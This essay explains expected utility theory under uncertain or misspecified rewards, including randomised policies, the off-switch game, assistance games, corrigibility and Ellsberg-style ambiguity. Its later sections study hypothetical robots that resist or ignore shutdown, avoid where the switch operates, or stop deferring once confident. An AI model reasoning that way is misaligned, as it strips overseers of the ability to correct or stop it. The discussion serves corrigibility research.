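# Why maximising expected utility can be the wrong target when the reward is uncertain or misspecified

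## Expected utility, uncertain rewards, and why a coin flip normally gains nothing

Expected utility theory describes how to choose between acts whose results are uncertain. An agent lists the possible results of each act, assigns each result a number for how good it would be, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and picks the act with the highest total. Economists use the theory to model buyers and investors, and philosophers debate it as a standard of rationality. Engineers use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. They call the number a reward and train the program to collect as much of it as possible on average.

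Expected utility theory takes utilities as given, but in practice they may be wrong. A person may be unsure what they want, or a programmer may write a score that leaves out something important. An agent that maximises such a score can do badly by the measure that matters, and rules that look irrational in a textbook, such as choosing at random, sometimes do better. The textbook case comes first because randomising gains nothing there, and the proof is short enough to show exactly what that result depends on.

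### Acts, states and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Taking the umbrella and leaving it at home are the *acts*. Rain and no rain are the *states*, features of the world outside the walker's control. An act and a state together fix an *outcome*, and a *utility function* assigns each outcome a number. Suppose rain has probability 0.6, and the walker values staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so the walker should take it. In general, if p(s) is the probability of state s and U(a, s) the utility of act a in that state, the expected utility of the act is

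EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) U(a, s).

The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Only the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which act is best. Alice's 10 and Bob's 10 therefore can't be compared, since nothing ties her unit to his.

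Utility is also different from money. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper could not, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

### What the theorems prove

An older argument for judging a bet by its expected value is that, over many independent repetitions of the bet, the average gain per bet is almost certain to be close to that value. This argument works for roulette, but it is much weaker for a choice of career, which a person makes a few times at most, or for a series of medical treatments in which one failure makes the next more likely.

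The more influential answer starts from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, considered an agent who compares lotteries, meaning options with a known probability for each prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
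- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing part of each with the same chance of some third thing does not reverse the order.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Its values come from the agent's own comparisons. For example, someone might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they find Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, their utility for Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's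 to Cardiff's.

In 1954 Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. If the ranking satisfies Savage's six axioms, it determines both a utility function and a single probability function, and the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility under those two functions. Under the best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, an agent comparing two acts can ignore any state in which both lead to the same outcome.

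People do violate these axioms, and some philosophers think they may do so rationally. In Maurice Allais's famous example, many people take a certain $2,400 over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets out of 100, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. When the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets is removed, many of the same people switch to the gamble, which violates independence. Even if the axioms are right, the theorems concern only value "according to the agent in question", in the encyclopedia's phrase. They start with an agent's consistent preferences and derive a utility function that describes them, so neither theorem supports a function that somebody else wrote down.

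### The designer's reward and the agent's reward

With machines, someone else usually writes the function. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model this with a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's preferences over outcomes are the *true reward*, r*. Because those preferences are too complex to write out, the agent works with an imperfect *proxy reward*, r̂. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, is one source of proxies. People choose between two outputs at a time, and engineers fit a neural network to predict the choices and infer a reward function from it. The agent then picks whatever maximises the expected value of r̂, while the designer judges the result by r*.

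Under *reward uncertainty*, the agent has several candidate reward functions and does not know which is right. Under *misspecification*, its reward function is wrong, or its set of candidates does not include the true one. An agent with a misspecified reward can satisfy all the axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and still behave in a way that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as "mathematically optimal but practically wrong".

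The designer may be coherent too. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers a case in which the goals are the designer's preferences over what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. If those preferences satisfy suitable axioms, a reward function that captures them exists, but the designer may not have written that function down. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants. They argue that a designer writes a reward with certain training situations in mind, so it may mislead the agent in a new one, such as terrain the designer never thought of.

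An agent has to choose what to do, given its probabilities and its reward function. Its designer has the separate problem of choosing which decision rule to build, given that the rule will run on a reward function that may be wrong. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* takes the designer's perspective. The utility function is external to the agent, which need not represent it, and the designer scores a whole program by its average performance over the environments it might meet.

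The action that maximises a proxy reward may not maximise the expected true reward. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes, with proxy rewards of 10 for the first and 8 for the second. The designer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the proxy omits some damage on the first route, in which case that route's true reward is −20. The second route's true reward is 8 either way. A robot that maximises the proxy always chooses the first route, correctly by that measure. By the designer's estimate, its expected true reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, compared with 8 for a robot built to take the second route.

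### Why a coin flip cannot raise expected utility

Making the robot choose between the routes by tossing a fair coin is worth 4.5, which is much better than the 1 it gets from the bad route but worse than the 8 it gets from the good one. The coin helps only because it keeps the robot off the bad route half the time, so the designer would do better with a fixed rule that always takes the good route.

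That pattern is general. Call a probability distribution over acts a *mixed act*, written δ, with δ(a) the probability of performing act a. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives the standard argument. The expected utility of the mixed act is

EU(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) EU(a).

The second step adds the same terms in a different order. The result is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the individual acts, and an average never exceeds the largest value in it. The best fixed act therefore has at least as high an expected utility as any random choice among the acts, such as a coin flip.

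Icard's example is a driver at an empty intersection with a stop sign. Stopping has a utility of −1.1 because of the lost time and wear. Driving through has a utility of 0 unless a patrol officer is watching, which has probability 0.1, and then the fine makes it −20. Driving through therefore has an expected utility of −2, so the driver should stop. Deciding by a fair coin gives −1.55. If the driver goes through with probability q, the expected utility is −1.1 − 0.9q, which falls as q rises. The two acts would tie only if the chance of a patrol were exactly 0.055, and then any coin, fair or biased, would be as good as either act.

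The independence axiom gives the same result without any numbers. Suppose B is at least as good as A. Then a gamble between A and B can be no better than a gamble between B and B, which is just B. Anyone who thinks a coin flip can be strictly better than both of its outcomes has to give up independence or change something else in the set-up.

Expected utility theory permits randomising between options that tie for best but never requires it, as Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*. It also gives no reason to prefer a fair coin to a loaded one, although people who toss coins usually want a fair one. Zollman also connects the result to the value of information. Someone who chooses by coin is choosing to know less about their next act than they could, and in the classical theory nobody should go out of their way to know less.

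Icard draws a test from the proof. Let V be any way of scoring mixed acts. If V is *convex*, meaning that a mixture never scores higher than the weighted average of its parts' scores, randomising cannot help. Expected utility is convex because it scores a mixture at exactly that average. So any argument that a random choice is strictly better must use a score that is not convex, and it is fair to ask where that score came from. The test also applies to designers. A designer who has probabilities for everything relevant and can build any fixed rule gains nothing from a random one.

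### Random policies and how to measure them

Machine learning researchers nonetheless often build agents that randomise their actions. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each situation. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given situation, such as stopping at a stop sign. A stochastic policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in situation s, such as stopping with probability 0.9 and driving through with probability 0.1.

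*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a).

With natural logarithms, a fair coin flip between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, the 0.9/0.1 policy has 0.33, and a deterministic policy has 0.

*KL divergence*, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy π has moved from some base policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

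If the base policy is a fair coin, the 0.9/0.1 policy has a KL divergence of 0.37 from it, and a policy that always stops has a divergence of 0.69. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the fair coin's divergence from the 0.9/0.1 policy is 0.51. The divergence is infinite if π sometimes takes an action that the base policy never takes, so a limit on KL divergence forbids such actions.

A *softmax policy* starts from the base policy and favours actions with high reward:

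π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the positive number β sets how random the policy is. In the stop sign example, the rewards are −1.1 for stopping and −2 for going through, and the base is a fair coin. At β = 1, the driver stops with probability 0.71. At β = 10, the probability is 0.52, close to the coin's 0.5. At β = 0.1, the driver goes through about once in 8,000 times.

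*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives the usual reason for this formula. In training from human feedback, engineers often maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, and the softmax policy is the exact solution. On expected utility alone, the softmax driver with β = 1 scores −1.36 and loses to the driver who always stops, who scores −1.1. With the KL penalty included, the softmax driver wins, with −1.45 against −1.79. The argument that a coin flip gains nothing does not apply here, because the penalty is not linear in the probabilities. The formula does not show whether the objective should include the penalty.

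An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions, works in much the same way. A drawback, which GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) stress in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, is that the optimal policy gives some probability to every action, including very bad ones.

Softmax can also model how people choose. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour by assuming that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value. A learner need not copy that randomness. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an apprentice with a deterministic policy can achieve a higher expected return than such an expert, because the expert sometimes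 takes inferior actions.

### Averaging over candidate rewards

On the orthodox view, this still holds when the agent does not know the reward function. Uncertainty about the reward is one more uncertainty about the state of the world, so the agent should average over the possible reward functions. It should not pursue each of two goals some of the time just because it cannot tell which is right.

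A household robot must bring a guest a drink without asking what they want. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the guest wanting tea and 0.4 to coffee, and the guest would be fairly content with hot chocolate either way.

| Act | Reward if the guest wants tea (0.6) | Reward if the guest wants coffee (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring tea | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Bring coffee | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Bring hot chocolate | 7 | 7 | 7 |

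The robot should always bring hot chocolate. Hot chocolate is good under both candidate rewards, though best under neither, so it has a higher average than the 5 expected from a coin flip between tea and coffee. Averaging can therefore produce caution without any randomness.

Ramachandran and Amir proved the general version for agents that act over many steps. For a fixed policy π, the long-run value of starting in some state is a sum of the rewards of all the states, each multiplied by a weight that reflects how often and how soon the policy reaches it. The weights depend on the policy and the environment. They do not depend on the rewards. Writing the weights as a vector w and the rewards as a vector R, the value is w · R, and so

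E[w · R] = w · E[R].

The policy with the highest expected value under an uncertain reward is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof from finite state spaces to much more general ones, provided that total rewards are bounded. GX-Chen and colleagues recall that some deterministic policy is always optimal for a single known reward function. Together, these results mean that reward uncertainty alone gives an agent no reason to randomise.

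The best plan can change if the agent will learn more about the reward later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that may later find out the true reward. If the expected wait grows without limit, maximising the average reward is optimal. If the agent may find out soon, it should also value positions from which it could do well under many different rewards. It is still maximising expected utility, but over whole plans that include what it will do once it knows the true reward.

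GX-Chen and colleagues hold that diverse behaviour is the rational response to reward uncertainty. This is consistent with a coin flip normally gaining nothing, because they measure success differently. Their criterion draws several actions independently from the same policy and counts only the best of them under each candidate reward. Suppose a question has two possible right answers, A and B, with equal probability, and the system draws two attempts. A policy that always gives A succeeds with probability 0.5, while one that picks A or B by fair coin succeeds with probability 0.75, because its two attempts often differ. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that with any number of equally likely candidates, each with its own single right answer, the unique best policy spreads its probability evenly over those answers. Randomness can help under Icard's test here because the best of several draws is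 not a linear function of the policy's probabilities. It makes up for the lack of coordination between the two attempts, since a system that could deliberately submit one A and one B would succeed every time.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* departs from the mean in a different way. It treats the reward of each output as random and derives a single number to replace it. If the chance that an output counts as optimal is exp(r/β), with rewards shifted so that the highest possible is 0, that number is β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean. With β = 1, a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or −2 counts as −0.57, although its average is −1. Uncertainty therefore makes an output look better than its average, which is odd for a rule meant to stop an agent from exploiting errors in its reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*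 is more cautious. It plans for the mean reward but aims for a policy that, with high probability, comes close to the best achievable return, because a high expected return may not be enough where safety is critical.

### What the argument assumes

The case for the average, and against the coin, needs five assumptions. The cases to come relax them one at a time.

Maximising expected utility assumes that the agent has probabilities it can trust, because expected utility can't be computed without p(s). Zollman describes a traveller who knows that the probability of her flight being late is between 20% and 70% but has no good reason to choose any figure in that range. Rules for these situations, such as choosing the option with the best worst case (maximin) or the smallest possible shortfall (regret), need not be convex in Icard's sense.

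The agent can learn the true reward only if it is among the candidates. Evidence can move probability between candidates, but it cannot give any to a reward function the agent never considered. Errors in the agent's model of people can also lead it to infer the wrong reward. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

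The candidate reward functions share a common scale, and the choice of drink depends on it. If the robot's coffee column had been written in units a tenth the size, its entries would read 0, 100 and 70, and the averages would be 6 for tea, 40 for coffee and 32.2 for hot chocolate. Coffee would then have the highest average, though nothing about the guest had changed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves each function's unit open, so it doesn't determine how many units of one function equal one unit of another.

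The proof that a coin flip gains nothing assumes that the agent remembers everything relevant and can carry out any plan it can describe. It compares a random choice between acts with each of those acts, so each must be available to the agent. A forgetful agent may be unable to carry out the best fixed plan, and Icard argues that randomness can substitute for memory in such an agent.

Finally, the proof assumes that the state does not react to the agent's policy, so p(s) stays the same whatever δ is. Icard's counterexample is a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your probabilities before choosing a throw. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, any fixed throw earns −1, while an even three-way mixture earns 0 on average because knowing the probabilities doesn't help the opponent. The value of the mixture is no longer the average of the values of its parts, because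 the opponent changes their throw in response to the policy.

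## A machine that can ask before it acts

A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants can often find out by asking. Maximising expected utility works well in this case if the robot has a reasonable *prior*, meaning the probabilities it starts with before it learns anything. The robot can then work out when a question is worth the trouble, and it has a reason to accept the answer, even if it is an order to switch off. Many of the objections to maximising expected utility concern robots without a reasonable prior.

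### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever the goal is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell was one of the four researchers who asked whether this reason disappears when the machine is unsure of its goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering a single action, worth U to a human. The human knows U and the robot has only probabilities for it. But the robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, so the two share every payoff. The robot moves first and has three options:

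- It can act straight away, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the action's value, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average, so a robot that couldn't ask would do nothing and get 0. If the robot can ask and does, an informed and rational human allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20. Asking therefore yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

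In general, the human's decision turns U into whichever is larger, U or 0. Asking yields the average of that larger number, while the best the robot can do alone is to act or not act on its average estimate. The value of asking is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The value of asking, E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0), can't be negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, the value of asking is strictly positive. Here it is 6 − 0 = 6, so the robot should ask as long as asking reduces utility by less than 6.

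The best policy is to ask every time. A coin that allowed the action with probability p would yield an expected utility of −2p, which is never better than doing nothing. The human's answer is valuable because, unlike the coin's, it depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that a robot never strictly prefers to wait if it thinks of the human as a random event, like lightning, that sometimes cuts the power. To prefer waiting, it has to treat the human's use of the switch as evidence about whether the action was a good idea.

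### How much an answer is worth

The incentive to ask shrinks as the robot grows more confident that acting is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks her utility could be anything from −40 to 60 with equal probability, booking has an expected utility of 10 and asking first has 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking has 40 and asking has 40.5, so Rob still gains by asking, but only by 0.5.

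Human mistakes also lower the value of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows the action and π′(U) its slope, and let C be the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The robot's gain from asking is then

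σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overrode it at random. The car is nearly certain of what to do and the toddler's decisions hardly follow U, so the first term is tiny and the car should keep driving.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Making it extremely unsure of everything, so that it always asked, made it less useful. The loss from excess uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

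The strongest argument for expected utility here is that some of its rivals can refuse to ask. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that is certain to use it properly. Neth points out that the theorem can fail for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or have imprecise probabilities, so these agents sometimes prefer not to know. In the running example, if each question reduces utility by 0.5, a robot that looks only at the worst case will never ask, because asking could end in a refusal and a loss of 0.5, while doing nothing always yields 0. The expected utility maximiser asks and gets 5.5.

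### Assistance games

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* builds a wider proposal on this idea. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. An *assistance game*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), formalises these principles. A human and a robot share a payoff function that only the human knows, and the robot learns about it from the human's actions. The human can also teach, since she knows the robot is watching.

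Russell accepts that a machine can average over reward functions when it has no way to learn more about them. If it can learn more, averaging too early is a mistake because it ignores the value of future evidence. The machine in an assistance game therefore also considers plans such as asking the human and then doing what she says.

For years, assistance games were mostly toy problems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach to solving them. AssistanceZero helps a player in the video game Minecraft whose goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

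### Acting before the goal is known

Sometimes the robot must act before anyone can answer. An Uber driver between jobs doesn't know where the next customer will want to go, but can still wait somewhere convenient for many customers. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, shows exactly how such an agent should balance the average reward it collects while waiting against its ability to pursue many possible goals afterwards.

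If the chance of learning the true reward is the same number p at every step, the agent can plan as though each state s had the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) × (mean reward of s) + p × (average over goals of the best total reward obtainable from s),

with future rewards discounted a little more heavily than before.

Suppose a robot can wait in a storeroom, where the mean reward is 5 per step, or in a corridor, where it is 3. Once the robot enters the storeroom, it can't leave. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before. The storeroom is worth 50 in total whatever the goal turns out to be, while from the corridor the robot could earn a total of 90 on average once it knows its goal. With p = 0.1, R′ is 9.5 for the storeroom and 11.7 for the corridor, so the robot should wait in the corridor. With p = 0.01, the figures are 5.45 and 3.87, so it should choose the storeroom. The two options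 are equally good when p is about 0.048.

Valuing its own future options gives an agent a reason to avoid side effects. A robot that permanently pushes a crate into a corner can no longer achieve any goal that needs the crate somewhere else. But an agent that values its options may also value staying switched on, or may wander too far away for people to correct it. Turner and colleagues warn that it may therefore be unwise to have an agent maximise its own ability to pursue goals.

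### When the prior is wrong

The action is again worth +10 or −20, and asking a question still subtracts 0.5. The true probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the robot now believes they are 0.99 and 0.01.

| Option | By the robot's beliefs | By the true odds |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 9.7 | −2 |
| Ask, then obey | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The robot acts without asking. Its reasoning is sound, given its beliefs. An answer would save it from a loss of 20 with probability 0.01, which raises its expected utility by 0.2, but asking lowers its utility by 0.5. Without that penalty, it would still ask. With the penalty, it stops asking once its probability for +10 rises above 0.975.

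A robot with a fixed rule of always asking would do better under the true odds, without needing to flip a coin. The rule lowers the expected payoff by 0.3 per decision if the robot's beliefs are right and raises it by 7.5 if the true odds are 0.6 and 0.4. A designer who sees more than about a 4% chance of the second possibility should impose the rule. The designer is then maximising expected utility, and could get the same behaviour by building that doubt into the robot's prior. A fixed rule is most useful when the designer suspects an error but can't say what it is.

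Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates this objection with a programming mistake. A *corrigible* system lets people correct it or shut it down. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so that the −50 appears as +54. A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because its reward function values that action at either 2 or 54, both more than the 1 for the safe action. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even with the best possible outcome in every other case, the average is −1.05.

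An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. The off-switch game theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. If those beliefs don't allow for a sign error, no amount of evidence will correct one.

Carey then considers hard-coding obedience to the switch. The human orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does anything else, which yields 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the places where the switch operates. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward equal to what it would have received by carrying on is better, but a robot that can gain even slightly by avoiding the switch will avoid it. Carey prefers a small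 shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is full of mistakes.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should disobey. It proves that a robot with a correct model does at least as well by acting on what it infers people want as by following every order, and does better when people make mistakes. A robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about disobeys too often, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. This suggests that designers should prefer models with too many features to models with too few.

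Milli and colleagues also proposed a test in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted the orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial and then takes the bad action forever, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

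### Mistakes, secrets and second rounds

Neth shows that a robot may decline to defer even if its prior is sound. In the hotel example, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Suppose there is a small probability ε that her answer is misleading, because she misspoke or is fooling herself. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%.

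This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that defers must do what Alice says, while one that only learns from her can hear her answer and ignore it. With ε at 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. That may be sensible if his prior is, but Neth argues that a prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to get right as a reward function, and the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers that job.

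Private information can have a similar effect even when the human never errs. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has some code that will delete files from a woman's computer. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

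| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should say yes only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would be 2. Partial measures are less reliable. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information, or letting the assistant send a few more messages, made the assistant ask less often. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should, including that the agent knows everything the human has observed.

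Repeated play brings another difficulty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first and the human orders it to shut down. The robot concludes that the first action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left in which the second might be good, so it stays on and waits. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, because an order to shut down then implies that neither action is worth doing. The essay also notes that a household robot that asked permission before touching each mug would be useless. The robots in its examples mostly fail by pausing or looking for more information, and seldom by going ahead with a plan that the human has just rejected.

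### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers because it has something to learn may stop deferring once it has learned it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on an AI alignment wiki, argues that this undermines the whole approach. Suppose a robot has narrowed human preferences down to two equally likely possibilities. Each gives 10 to its own ideal outcome and 0 to the other's, and both give 5 to a compromise. If the robot shuts down, people will reach an outcome worth 7 under whichever possibility is correct, so it should shut down rather than compromise. But it may also be able to resist shutdown, study people until it knows which possibility is correct, and then pursue that possibility's ideal outcome, which is worth 10.

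A robot has a reason to protect itself even before it finishes learning, if it can foresee that it will learn enough later. Making the question unanswerable doesn't help, because a robot that can learn nothing more will maximise the average of the remaining possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. In their game, the human's use of the switch is the only source of information, and they warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also concludes that deference depends on where else the robot can get its information, as well as on how accurate its probabilities are.

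Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that a machine with a weak prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing, and could become certain of something terrible only if its prior had ruled out the truth from the start. He added that even then, a substitute for the true utility function that secured 99.9% of the possible utility would probably serve people far better than their own efforts.

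Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people can state today would produce an average far from real human values. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the two disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

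That seems right, and it leads back to Carey's argument. If the true preferences are among the robot's candidates and it interprets people correctly, a robot that has finished learning will do what they want, and little is lost when it stops deferring. If the true preferences are missing, more evidence can make the robot surer of a wrong answer, so that it stops deferring just when people need the off switch. Yudkowsky's claim about every rule that people can state is a prediction that the exchange doesn't prove. Russell's 99.9% is an assumption about how much utility survives, and a reward function that looks almost right on paper can lose much more than 0.1%.

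### Looking beyond uncertainty

Some recent work keeps the off-switch game but changes the robot's information or preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's choice as a message the robot learns from, and adds human error, options the human cannot rank against each other, and a cost for sending messages. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe machine needs incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as well as uncertainty. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank another so completely that no amount of the second can make up for a loss of the first.

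*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several separate utility functions in a strict order, so success at its task can't make up for a loss on a higher-ranked safety goal. This approach doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences, so the agent can be sure of its task and still have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The designer still has to define a working switch. In the paper, a switch works if the agent, after waiting and receiving an order to stop, would end up in one of a specified set of "off" states.

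## Choosing when no probabilities are given: the urn and the two treatments

A robot in the off-switch game always has probabilities to work with, though they may be wrong. Other agents have no good reason to settle on any particular probabilities. Economists call this *ambiguity* and reserve *risk* for cases like roulette, where everyone knows the odds. Some rules for choosing under ambiguity rank deciding by coin flip above choosing any act outright. These rules evaluate random choices differently from expected utility theory, and critics doubt that the coin flip still offers an advantage once the coin has landed.

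### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 balls, some red and the rest black. The proportion in the first is unknown, while the second holds exactly 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays 1 if a ball drawn at random has that colour and 0 otherwise. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer the second urn for either colour. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) says that many laboratory experiments have confirmed this pattern.

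No probability for red can explain this preference. Someone who prefers the second urn when betting on red must think that red has a probability below 1/2 in the first. If they also prefer the second urn when betting on black, they must think that black has a probability below 1/2 in the first too, which is impossible because the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, use a version in which the known urn is slightly worse. It holds 49 white balls and 51 red, and people may bet only on white. The other holds 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion, and people may bet on either colour. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, suggested in 1961 that anyone tempted by the known urn should instead toss a fair coin and bet on green for heads or yellow for tails.

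| Bet | Chance of winning if the ball is green | Chance of winning if the ball is yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Let the coin pick green or yellow | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bet on green alone or yellow alone could have no chance of winning. Whatever the urn contains, the coin gives a one-half chance of winning, so it beats white in both columns.

Expected utility theory can handle this problem. Whatever probabilities the agent gives green and yellow, at least one of them must be ½ or more. An expected utility maximiser therefore doesn't need the coin and will never bet on white. Raiffa meant the coin as an argument against people who prefer the known urn.

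### Maximin expected utility

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that makes sense of betting on white. The agent has a set C of probability distributions that it takes seriously. It works out an act's expected utility under each of them and scores the act by the lowest result:

V(a) = min over p in C of Σₛ p(s) U(a, s).

The agent then picks the act with the highest score. Economists call this rule *maximin expected utility*. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility maximisation.

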